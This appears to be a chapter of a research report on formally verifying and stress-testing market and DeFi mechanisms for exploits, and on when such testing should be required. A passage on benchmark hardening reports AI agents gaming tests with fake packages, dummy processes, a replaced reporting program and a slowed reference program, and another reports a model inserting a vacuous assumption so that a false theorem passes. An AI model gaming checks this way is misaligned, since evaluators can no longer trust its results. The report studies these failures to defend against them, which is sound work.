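For a given starting state, a set of waiting transactions and a list of trades that the miner may add, the tool tries to prove that the miner cannot gain more than a stated amount. If the miner can gain more, the tool returns a strategy for doing so. In one historical case, a trader made 76 ether from a price difference between SushiSwap and Uniswap V2, and the tool found that a miner could have made 123 ether.

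The amounts can also remain unknown, so that one result covers many cases. The researchers modelled a vote that counts the tokens people have committed at a single moment, along with a bet that pays if the vote passes. Let x be the number of tokens available as a flash loan, y the number already committed in favour and z the number committed against. The tool found that an attacker can win the vote and the bet whenever:

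x > z − y

For example, if 40 million tokens favour a proposal and 100 million oppose it, an attacker who can borrow more than 60 million tokens for a single transaction can pass it.

A designer can use the tool to test a change before anyone makes it. MakerDAO did not take its prices from Uniswap, but many other programs did something similar. The researchers simulated a switch to Uniswap prices with MakerDAO's riskiest loans and found that a miner could have earned $542,827 by reordering trades and forcing the sale of borrowers' collateral.

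The researchers also estimated that about 56 million dollars a month could have been extracted through the three exchanges in 2021. They sampled 1,000 blocks from each month, found 1.5 million dollars in the 2021 sample, and scaled up. The estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out any trades the miner might add. But it measures how much more a user who colludes with the miner gains from the best order of transactions than from the worst, and the gain over an ordinary order would be smaller. The figure shows that the order of transactions was worth a lot of money, but it is neither a measure of actual losses nor a proved limit on what could be extracted.

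The proved limits also account only for added transactions that fit templates supplied by the tool's user, so an attacker who adds another kind of transaction might exceed them. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that with more computing power the tool could cover every way of calling the modelled contracts, except transactions that create new contracts.

Checking every possible order of transactions would take a lot of computation, because the number of orders grows extremely fast. Nine transactions have 362,880 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The researchers reduced the work by skipping orders that lead to the same result, such as those that only swap two trades on unrelated exchanges. They still completed the search only for blocks with at most nine relevant transactions. For larger blocks they tried 400,000 random orders, about 11 percent of the total for ten transactions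 and 1 percent for eleven. On the smaller blocks, trying 1 percent of the orders usually found about 70 percent of the extractable value. Random search therefore gives a useful estimate of the extractable value but not an upper limit on it.

### Security when programs are combined

*Clockwork Finance* uses extractable value to define when a new program is safe to add to a system. If MEV is the extractable value for a miner, the new program is ε-composable when:

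MEV after adding it ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV before

Suppose a betting program lets a user stake 100 ether and pays back 200 if a certain pool ever holds more ether than tokens. The pool holds 900 ether and 1,000 tokens. Some users are waiting to sell it a total of 120 ether, and others are waiting to sell it tokens, which would bring the price back down. A miner can place a bet, put all the ether sales first and claim the reward while the pool holds 1,020 ether and 882 tokens. If the extractable value was 20 ether without the betting program and is 120 with it, the program meets the criterion only for an ε of 5 or more. A smaller set of waiting trades might not have moved the price far enough, so whether a program is safe to add can change from one day to the next.

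This criterion does not separate exploits from ordinary arbitrage. Adding a second copy of the same exchange fails the test whenever the two pools' prices differ, because a miner can trade between them. Priyadarshini and Bartoletti raise the related objection that a program giving away tokens increases the system's extractable value by the amount it gives away, even if nobody has to manipulate another program to collect them. Their interference score, introduced in connection with the bZx attack, is zero for such a program because an attacker can take the same amount with or without access to the other programs.

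They also proved that adding other programs to the surrounding system can raise the score but never lower it. A low score in a small test environment therefore does not guarantee a low score on a busy blockchain. The score also applies to only one state. A program that holds no money scores zero even if it has flaws, so a designer should calculate the score with the deposits they expect after launch.

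### Machine-checked proofs about exchanges

Pusceddu and Bartoletti (2024), in *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover*, proved economic properties of constant-product pools. One theorem gives the most profitable trade for someone who can value both tokens at outside prices. If the pool holds r units of the token they sell and q of the token they buy, with outside prices p and w, the best amount to sell is:

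√(wrq/p) − r

Suppose a pool holds 6 units of a token worth 4 dollars and 18 of a token worth 3 dollars. The trader should sell √(3 × 6 × 18/4) − 6 = 3 units of the first token. They receive 6 units of the second, exchanging 12 dollars' worth of tokens for 18 dollars' worth. The theorem shows that any other amount would earn less, and Lean checked the proof for all positive reserves and prices.

Their model uses real numbers, so it has no rounding and could not reveal a flaw like Balancer's. It also leaves out fees, and it assumes that a trade either delivers the exact amount the user expects or fails, which rules out sandwich trades. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (2026) addresses fees. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* proves what the best possible sandwich strategy is in a model of an automated market maker.

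According to Pusceddu and Bartoletti, earlier work in Coq on the exchange Dexter2 proved that the exchange's recorded balances always matched its past transactions, and generated a deployable program from the verified definition. Those proofs about bookkeeping in a runnable program complement the Lean proofs, which concern traders' profits in a simplified exchange.

A proof assistant can also expose unnecessary or missing assumptions, because every theorem must list its assumptions explicitly. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026) classifies automated market makers according to a set of basic rules for trades. While developing the theory, its authors removed assumptions one at a time in Lean to see which steps of the proof failed, which allowed them to shorten the list. A designer could do the same with a safety proof to find which assumptions the mechanism needs.

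### Auctions and order matching

In 2015, Marco Caminati, Manfred Kerber, Christoph Lange and Colin Rowat used Isabelle to verify a VCG auction that sells several items at once and accepts bids on packages. They proved basic properties, for example that the auction allocates all the items and never charges a negative price. They then generated the auction program from the verified definition. This matters because a written description can leave cases undefined, such as a tie between two sets of winning bids, leaving the programmer to guess what the designer wanted.

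Incentive compatibility is harder to verify because the proof has to compare what a bidder gets from a truthful bid with what it would get from every possible false one. Gilles Barthe and co-authors verified it for a complicated randomised mechanism in 2016. They pointed out that participants can then rely on the checker without understanding the proof.

Stock exchanges often open and close the day with an auction that collects buy and sell orders and matches them all at once. In 2021, Raja Natarajan, Suneel Sarswat and Abhishek Kr Singh used Coq to verify matching programs for such auctions. They proved that their programs satisfy rules regulators expect, such as that nobody pays more than their stated limit and that higher bids take priority over lower ones. They also proved that the rules determine the result closely enough for a regulator to detect violations by comparing an exchange's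 output with that of a verified program, and they tried this on real market data.

In 2015, Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore used their automated prover, Imandra, to analyse a private trading venue run by the bank UBS. The American securities regulator had just fined UBS over the venue, partly because some traders could get ahead of others by placing orders at fractions of a cent. Ignatovich and Passmore modelled the venue's rules for deciding which of two orders comes first, and used Imandra to check whether the ranking was transitive. It found a counterexample, in which order A came before B and B before C, but A did not come before C.

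A simplified rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the larger of two orders comes first if both are firm, and otherwise the earlier one comes first:

- Order A is firm, for 100 shares, and arrives third.
- Order B is firm, for 50 shares, and arrives first.
- Order C is not firm and arrives second.

A comes before B because it is larger, B comes before C because it is earlier, and C comes before A because it is earlier. The rules therefore don't determine who trades first, and the result depends on how the program sorts its list. A trader who worked out the sorting method might be able to get ahead by adding a third order. Ignatovich and Passmore built their model from UBS's description of the venue, so the flaw they found is in the written rules, and the running program may or may not have had it.

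### Proofs written by language models

Until recently, proofs about real software took years of expert work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with only about 8,700 lines of code. With language models, such proofs take much less work to write. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a model's mistakes do little harm in this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that experts can verify separately.

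In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely without help.

The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned OSS-Fuzz's tests into specifications and proved that the compiled test programs would not crash or misuse memory. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes'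 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs and hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system.

An advantage of working on compiled code is that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Anthropic's proofs concern RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a more complicated and much more common type. Experts guided the language models in that project.

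These results show that proofs now take less work to write, but these proofs do not cover economic properties. Balancer's program rounded 17.99 down to 17 and Harvest's overvalued deposits, but neither program crashed, so a tester would need a different specification to catch either flaw.

category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of an economic property. On the blockchain in question, an account could spend its money after the network had accepted a transaction but before the transaction was executed. The network would then have done work that nobody paid for. The blockchain requires accounts to keep a reserve, with an exception that lets some of them transfer their whole balance. The developers proved in Rocq that, even with this exception, every accepted transaction can pay at least its fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when language models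 were much less useful for such work.

### Faulty models and specifications

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the model matches the program or that the theorem is what the designer needed. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that these last two points have become the main difficulties now that proofs are easy to produce.

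Researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned what was essentially a textbook model of the method Etcd is based on. The model passed every check but had little in common with the real program. Across several leading language models, nearly all the generated models had correct syntax, but their average score for matching the actual code was about 46 percent.

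A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions can never hold. In another example, the same researchers gave a language model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The model translated the statement into Lean but required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean accepts the theorem. In a separate study, 89.5 percent of an agent's translations of advanced mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original statement.

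A similar mistake in an economic proof could be costly. Suppose an agent must prove that a lending program cannot lose money, and adds the assumption that no price moves by more than 1 percent between two transactions. The theorem may be correct, but it does not rule out losses to an attacker who uses a flash loan to move the price further.

Two quick checks can reveal many of these errors. The designer can confirm that realistic states of the mechanism satisfy all the assumptions, which would have exposed the false statement about powers of 3. The designer can also add a known flaw to the model and see whether the proof still succeeds. A proof that the example pool is safe should fail if the program is changed to round payments up. If it doesn't, the specification is too weak or the model leaves out rounding.

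### Omitted markets, behaviour and cost

Even a faithful model leaves out things that can affect the mechanism. Anyone can add a program to a public blockchain, and *Clockwork Finance* warns that a flaw in one deployed much later can make an existing program exploitable. The attack on Casper was also a failure of composition, since the proof covered voting but not mining. A designer can account for an omitted market by letting its prices take any value in the model. The proof will often fail, but the failure shows which outside prices the mechanism depends on. The designer can then prove a weaker statement, for example that lenders lose nothing as long as the reported price is within 20 percent of the true one. Someone still has to check whether an attacker could push the reported price outside that range.

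Proofs also differ in what they assume about participants. The proof about the example pool covers every possible sequence of trades, so it holds whatever the traders want and however foolishly they trade. A proof of strategyproofness relies on assumptions about what bidders want, so it does not cover bidding software with a budget or a target return. An equilibrium proof also assumes that everyone else follows the equilibrium strategy. Because an invariant needs no such assumptions, designers should generally use one to protect a mechanism's funds when they can, rather than rely on an argument that nobody would want to take them.

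Computing power limits how much detail a formal model can include. Multiplication, division and rounding are hard for automated provers, and so are long sequences of transactions. Designers therefore simplify the arithmetic or limit the number of steps, as Certora and *Clockwork Finance* did. Trail of Bits recommends using large numbers of generated inputs to test what a formal model leaves out. For an exchange, those inputs should include nearly empty pools and trades of only a few units, where rounding errors are largest.

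## Repairing the rules and deciding whether to deploy

A successful search gives the designers a list of actions that made money in a simulation. Before they change any rules, they need to know whether the strategy works on the real code, which of its steps matter and which rule makes it profitable. If the search finds no exploit, one may still exist, so they have to decide how much of other people's money to risk on the mechanism.

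### From exploit to repair

Suppose a simulated attacker with 50 accounts makes a steady profit as a buyer in the example marketplace for data-cleaning jobs. The testers replay its actions on a private copy of the system, then remove accounts and actions one at a time, keeping only those that the profit depends on. The exploit may need only one extra account and one false offer. As in the planted flaw described earlier, the false offer lowers the second-lowest offer, which sets the price, from 8 dollars to 6.50.

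To find the rule responsible, the testers change one rule at a time and rerun the short version. Several changes would remove the profit, at different costs to honest users:

- Charge a fee for every offer. The fee would have to be about 1.50 dollars, the buyer's gain from the false offer. With ten sellers competing, honest sellers would pay 15 dollars in fees over an 8-dollar job.
- Pay the winner its own offer. False offers would no longer affect the price, but sellers would have to guess how far above their costs to bid, and some jobs would go to the wrong seller.
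- Reject offers from accounts linked to the buyer. Honest sellers could still offer their true cost, but the check would sometimes reject a genuine seller who shares an address or a bank account with the buyer.

The third repair is probably the best if such mistakes are rare. The designers can check this by running the market without an attacker before and after the repair and comparing honest users' profits.

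Next, the testers train a new attacker from scratch. The old one has learned to rely on false offers, so its failure under the new rules would be weak evidence that the rules work. A new attacker might discover that a buyer can state a maximum price of $6.50, which has the same effect if the marketplace never charges more than the stated maximum. Sellers can see this maximum, so the designers may decide to allow it as hard bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that the designers could not remove every incentive of this kind without giving up something else.

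In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle for benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to score AI agents. A benchmark is a reward scheme, and an agent can sometimes collect the reward without doing the task. The researchers found that this was possible in 323 of 1,968 tasks. Agents cheated in three ways on a task to set up a virtual display, so blocking one would have left the other two. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others ran a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports screen sizes with one that printed the expected answer.

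Their system uses three language-model agents. An attacker gets up to three attempts to pass the test without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the scoring program to block the attack. A solver then tries to do the task honestly, and the system discards the change if the solver fails. The cycle runs up to ten times.

The honest solver is essential because a fixer can easily block legitimate behavior along with exploits. To save money on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, the researchers checked repairs against a single reference solution. That solution did not use one of the legitimate ways to load code, so a repair that blocked this method passed the check. A designer who tests a repaired market with only one type of honest trader could make the same mistake.

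The repairs worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate of publicly known attacks fell from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal-Bench. KernelBench tasks share a scoring program, so a repair made for one task protects the rest, which probably explains much of the difference. The repairs also worked against stronger attackers than the one used to develop them. The success rate of a stronger model attacking without hints fell from 76 percent to zero on KernelBench and from 39 to 17 percent on Terminal-Bench.

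A new repair can reopen an old exploit. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping an archive of every successful attack and rerunning all of them after each change. The designers accept new rules only if no archived attack does noticeably more damage than it did under the old ones. This is easy to automate, but it protects only against known attacks.

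Some flaws will survive any number of small repairs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a similar loop that reduced successful attacks on benchmarks to nearly zero in three rounds when the original design was good, and that stops when the remaining flaws would require a redesign. In some cases even a redesign is not enough. Ng and Shen cite a proof that when contracts cannot cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what would be best for the group.

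### Repairs that punish

Designers often deter an exploit with a penalty instead of making it impossible. Zhang and colleagues propose that participants put down a deposit large enough that the part the marketplace can confiscate covers the largest gain from a single attack. If an attack can earn 300 dollars and the marketplace can confiscate 60 percent of a deposit, the deposit must be at least 500 dollars. If the marketplace catches only half of the cheats, the deposit must be at least 1,000 dollars.

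The researchers simulated a version of the rating fraud described earlier, in which attackers earn a good reputation in one kind of work and then cheat in another. With a single reputation score for all kinds of work, 38 percent of attacks succeeded. The researchers' scheme keeps separate but linked scores and confiscates deposits after proven fraud. It cut the success rate to 3 percent, or to 33 percent without confiscation. Attackers still made a small profit when only a quarter of the frauds produced proof.

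The scheme detected 95 percent of attackers but also flagged 55 percent of honest participants. In a market with 10 attackers and 90 honest participants, it would flag about 10 of the attackers and 49 of the others. A tester who reported only the fall in successful attacks would have recommended the scheme without showing that it flags most honest participants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require better thresholds, appeals and human oversight.

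### Market designers that learn

In the repair cycle described so far, people choose the new rule, but a program can also search for one. *How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?* (Zhu, Bu and colleagues, 2023) lists the choices open to an electricity market's designer, such as price limits and penalties for missed deliveries. It proposes simulating power companies that learn under each option and comparing measures such as efficiency and competitiveness. A person still has to choose which combinations of options to try.

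*Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) makes the market designer a learning agent too. The designer sets a cap on the price of electricity, while simulated companies learn how much to offer for sale. The companies are rewarded for profit, and the designer is rewarded according to a measure of social welfare in which the weight on consumers relative to producers can be adjusted.

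In their model, each megawatt-hour costs 40 dollars to produce, and buyers will pay 500 − 2Q dollars per megawatt-hour when Q megawatt-hours are for sale. Without a price cap, a monopolist earns the most by selling 115 megawatt-hours at 270 dollars each. If the designer sets a cap of 100 dollars, the monopolist can no longer push the price above 100 by holding back supply, so it sells 200 megawatt-hours. Its profit falls from 26,450 to 12,000 dollars, and consumers' gain rises from 13,225 to 40,000 dollars. A designer that cares only about consumers should lower the cap almost to 40 dollars.

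The learned caps and prices broadly followed this pattern. Prices were high when the designer favoured producers and fell towards cost as the weight on consumers increased. But the results varied a lot between scenarios, even though the designer controlled only one number. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues do not offer these results as policy advice. In reality, a cap close to the running cost would be a poor rule because companies could not recover the cost of building power plants, a cost the model leaves out.

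The same experiments show how the choice of learning algorithm can mislead a designer. Companies that learn independently treat their rivals as part of the environment, which keeps changing as the rivals learn. In a simple market, three such learners predicted their own profits almost perfectly, which made training look finished, but each could still have earned more by changing its bid. In a market where companies chose both price and quantity, independent learners made higher profits than learners whose training took everyone's bids into account. A designer who saw only the independent learners would have overestimated how much companies could gain by strategic bidding.

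Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues proved that learners with access to everyone's actions eventually estimate their payoffs correctly, if the number of actions is finite and every relevant combination keeps occurring. This does not guarantee that neural-network agents, like those in the price-cap experiment, will reach an equilibrium, so it is safer to calculate directly how much each company could still gain by changing its strategy.

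Later designs use language models, which can rewrite rules as well as adjust numbers. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a language model acting as designer can add statements to the players' instructions or change how many rounds of discussion they have, an approach the paper describes as fairly basic. Zhang and colleagues propose a fuller version in which one agent writes the rules, a second looks for loopholes, a simulation measures the damage, and a third agent explains which clause failed. The rules change only after the second agent has had time to find a strong attack, because stopping a weak one would achieve little. The researchers have not yet tested this part of their proposal.

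Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that designers should adjust a market's functions together. They simulated a prediction market in which a sponsor with a fixed budget paid for trading support, a program that monitored the news, and reviews of disputed outcomes. The market's overall score was 2.62 when they tuned each of these functions and the trading rule for its own goal, and 4.69 when they tuned them jointly. The value of a single improvement depended on what was already in place. Perfect trading support added 0.37 to the score if it came first and nothing if it came last.

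One payment rule created an exploit. When the sponsor paid the monitoring program for each report, the program repeated old news, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market. Paying only for new evidence avoided this.

A repair tested with only one kind of trader may fail with another. With programmed traders, executing orders in batch auctions turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models traded instead, batching still improved the market as a whole but no longer protected the slow traders.

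A market may also be less trustworthy if a learning program keeps changing its rules. Participants can't easily audit learned rules, and they may be able to manipulate the updates, as advertisers can when a platform sets minimum prices from past bids. Chen and colleagues suggest training the rules in advance, fixing them for the life of each contract and changing them only on a public schedule. If the benefit disappears under these restrictions, they would keep the fixed rules. For most designers, a learning program is therefore more useful for proposing rules before launch than for changing them afterwards.

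### What a failed search shows

Suppose the testers run the same search 15 times with different random starting points, and every run fails. If each run independently has a chance p of finding an exploit, the chance that all 15 fail is (1 − p)¹⁵. This equals 5 percent when p is about 18 percent, so 18 percent is the 95 percent upper limit on a single run's chance of success. For n failed runs, the limit is:

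1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An 18 percent chance per run is still high, because an attacker who ran the same search another 15 times would have a 95 percent chance of finding an exploit. Reducing the limit to 1 percent takes 299 failed runs, and an attacker may be able to run more.

The limit also applies only to that search method, with the same simulator, list of actions and information. In the reactive-power market, one algorithm found no exploit while another found a large one every time. More runs of the first algorithm would have lowered the calculated limit without making the market safer.

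Zhong and colleagues describe a KernelBench task that scored a program by dividing the running time of a reference program by the program's own running time. An agent could raise its score by slowing down the reference, and one agent obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times this way. Attackers that could not read the scoring code never found this trick in 49 attempts, so by the formula their chance of finding it is below about 6 percent per attempt. Attackers that could read the code found it twice. Thieves can usually read the code on a public blockchain, so a search without access to it is weak evidence of the real risk there.

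To estimate the chance that an exploit exists, a tester also needs to know how often the search misses one. Suppose experience with similar mechanisms suggests a 20 percent chance of a serious exploit. If the search detects 90 percent of planted flaws, and real exploits are equally easy to find, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 2.4 percent. If it detects only 30 percent, the chance is still 15 percent. The 20 percent is a guess, but the calculation shows why it is hard to interpret a search that finds nothing without knowing its detection rate.

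### Conditions for release

Designers who insist on ruling out every exploit will never launch, so they need to limit what an undiscovered one could cost. It is best to set the conditions before the search begins, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad result. For the example marketplace, they might be:

- A solver, a learning agent and a language-model agent with the source code have all searched for exploits, and the designers have repaired or openly accepted everything they found.
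- A proof covers the most expensive failure, which here would be paying out more money than the marketplace holds for its users.
- For the first three months, the marketplace limits deposits, job sizes and withdrawals.
- Staff monitor the health scores from the test and can stop trading.
- Anyone who reports an exploit privately receives a bounty.

Limits matter most when an attack is fast. Being able to halt trading would not have stopped the bZx attack, which finished within one transaction. Suppose the marketplace holds 2 million dollars and lets users withdraw no more than 20,000 dollars an hour in total. If staff take five hours to notice an attack and stop it, the thief gets at most 100,000 dollars. But if honest users all wanted to leave at once, it would take more than four days for them to withdraw their money.

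A launch without attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who finds a flaw while the limits are low may wait until the designers raise them. Raising the limits in small steps and repeating the search for exploits before each step reduces this risk. A bounty also helps, because an attacker who waits might lose the opportunity if somebody else reports the flaw first. But a $10,000 bounty will not tempt a thief who expects to get away with $2 million, so the bounty should grow with the amount at risk.

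Monitoring systems and trading halts also need testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which sets standards for trading venues, requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event and tests of trading halts before their first use. Designers should also specify in writing who can stop trading and on what grounds, because someone who can halt a market while holding a position in it could exploit that power for profit.

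### What the law already requires

Stock markets already have detailed testing rules. In Europe, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a counterpart to the regulation on venues, requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to stress-test their systems every year and monitor their algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule for brokers in 2010 and Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges' computer systems, in 2014.

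| Rules | Who must comply | Main tests and controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for firms | Investment firms that trade with algorithms | Tests of new algorithms away from the live market; limits on orders and positions; annual stress test |
| EU rules for venues | Exchanges and other trading venues | Tests before a system's launch or update; capacity for twice the highest message rate of the past five years; trading halts |
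| US market access rule | Brokers with access to an exchange | Automatic blocks on orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be errors; annual review |
| US Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies and some other market systems | Capacity, security and resilience of computer systems; stress tests; annual review |

None of these rules requires anyone to search a market's own rules for a profitable exploit. The closest European wording requires a venue's testing to ensure that its system "does not behave in an unintended manner". An exchange with a race for stale quotes would pass that test, because it handles messages in the order its operator intended. The scenarios listed for a venue's yearly stress test include surges of messages and failures of the venue's own functions, but not traders looking for a profit.

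The checks on participants' software are also limited. Members of a venue must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how they did the tests. The venue must offer a suitable test environment, but members can test elsewhere, and the venue does not have to check whether their tests were adequate.

Two other parts of American law come closer to requiring a test of whether a market is exploitable. Stock exchanges must submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, and their rules must be designed to prevent manipulation. Futures exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", although they can often certify new contracts themselves. Either kind of exchange can meet its requirements with a written argument, without having to train an attacker or show that a search would have found a known flaw.

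In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which mainly affects firms and covers governance, testing and outsourcing. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the briefing is not binding, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, even though the regulation for firms never mentions AI. Linklaters, another law firm, says the briefing is meant to make national regulators more consistent in how they supervise stress tests and controls on orders.

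In October, ESMA removed outdated answers from its guidance on market structure, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026). ESMA's September risk report, the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), has sections on prediction markets and on the cyber risks of frontier AI. The regulator is therefore monitoring both, but a risk report does not require testing.

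These rules also don't cover most of the mechanisms with the best-documented exploits. An advertising auction is not a securities exchange, and a program on a public blockchain may have no operator that a regulator could order to test it.

### When testing pays

A rough estimate of the benefit of a test multiplies three numbers:

expected saving = q × d × L

Here q is the chance that somebody would exploit a serious flaw during the period, d is the chance that the test leads to a repair first, and L is the loss from the attack if it doesn't. Suppose a marketplace holds 2 million dollars, an attack would take all of it, q is 5 percent a year, and d is 50 percent. The expected saving over a year is 50,000 dollars, so a test that costs 30,000 dollars, including repairs and the launch delay, is worth doing. With the same cost and chances, the test is worth doing whenever the possible loss exceeds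 1.2 million dollars.

If the marketplace limits its losses to 100,000 dollars, the same test saves only 2,500 dollars, which is less than it costs. A cheaper test might still be worthwhile. Scans with language-model agents have cost little more than a dollar per contract, so 200 dollars could pay for many attempts. Even if they found only 10 percent of serious flaws, they would save 500 dollars. This supports running cheap scans on nearly every mechanism that holds money, and expensive searches only where the stakes are high.

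The operator's own calculation can be different. Suppose it has only 200,000 dollars of its own and would go bankrupt after an attack. It can lose at most 200,000 dollars, so the test saves it 5,000 dollars a year and costs 30,000. It will rationally skip the test, even though its users would gain far more than the test costs.

### Should testing be compulsory?

This gap between the operator's loss and its users' loss is the best argument for a legal duty. Users can't easily protect themselves, since few can read the code or judge an audit. Attacks are getting cheaper as language models improve, which raises q for every mechanism already in use. A designer who tested two years ago may now face attackers with much better tools than the testers had.

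One objection to requiring tests is their cost. A 30,000-dollar test is a minor expense for an exchange that holds 100 million dollars, but a project that holds 50,000 dollars could not afford it. A uniform requirement would therefore favour large companies and might keep out a new market with better rules. Scaling the requirement to the amount of other people's money at risk would answer most of this objection.

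False assurance is harder to avoid. Balancer lost its users' money despite several security reviews. A certificate could increase losses if it encourages people to deposit more. In the example above, the expected loss before the test is 5 percent of $2 million, or $100,000 a year. The test halves the risk, but if the certificate attracts deposits until the marketplace holds $5 million, the expected loss rises to $125,000 a year. Regulators should require operators to report what the search covered and how many planted flaws it found, and should not let them advertise that they passed.

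Publishing the results could also help attackers, as the early description of arbitrage bots on Ethereum may have done. An operator could instead report the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the scope of the search until it has made the repairs. European venues already share the results of conformance tests, which check that a member's software works with the venue's system, only with that member. Other markets may run the same code, as some did with Balancer's, so their operators need a private warning.

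Designers can commission audits even when none are required, as many blockchain projects do. Voluntary audits are quicker to arrange than mandatory ones and can adapt to new methods, but the operator chooses the scope and can leave out the part most likely to fail. Staged launches are cheaper and protect users even from flaws that no search would find. They work less well for mechanisms that cannot start small, such as a national electricity market or a one-time spectrum auction.

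Making operators liable for losses would encourage testing without prescribing a method that may soon be out of date. But liability does little when the operator is anonymous or has much less money than its users could lose, as in the example. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem, since an insurer that has to pay for losses has a reason to demand good tests. The insurer would still need to estimate the risk, which is hard for a new mechanism because past losses are a poor guide.

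A limited duty to search for exploits seems justified for operators that hold large amounts of other people's money and could not repay it. They would have to commission an independent search, repeat it after important rule changes and report the results in confidence. European venues already need an independent assessor, or at least a separate department, for their annual capacity reviews. Smaller operators could choose between the same search and a firm limit on losses. The case for this duty rests on estimates like those above rather than a comparison of markets with and without it. Regulators should therefore try it on a few kinds of market first and record whether the searches find flaws that operators' own tests missed.
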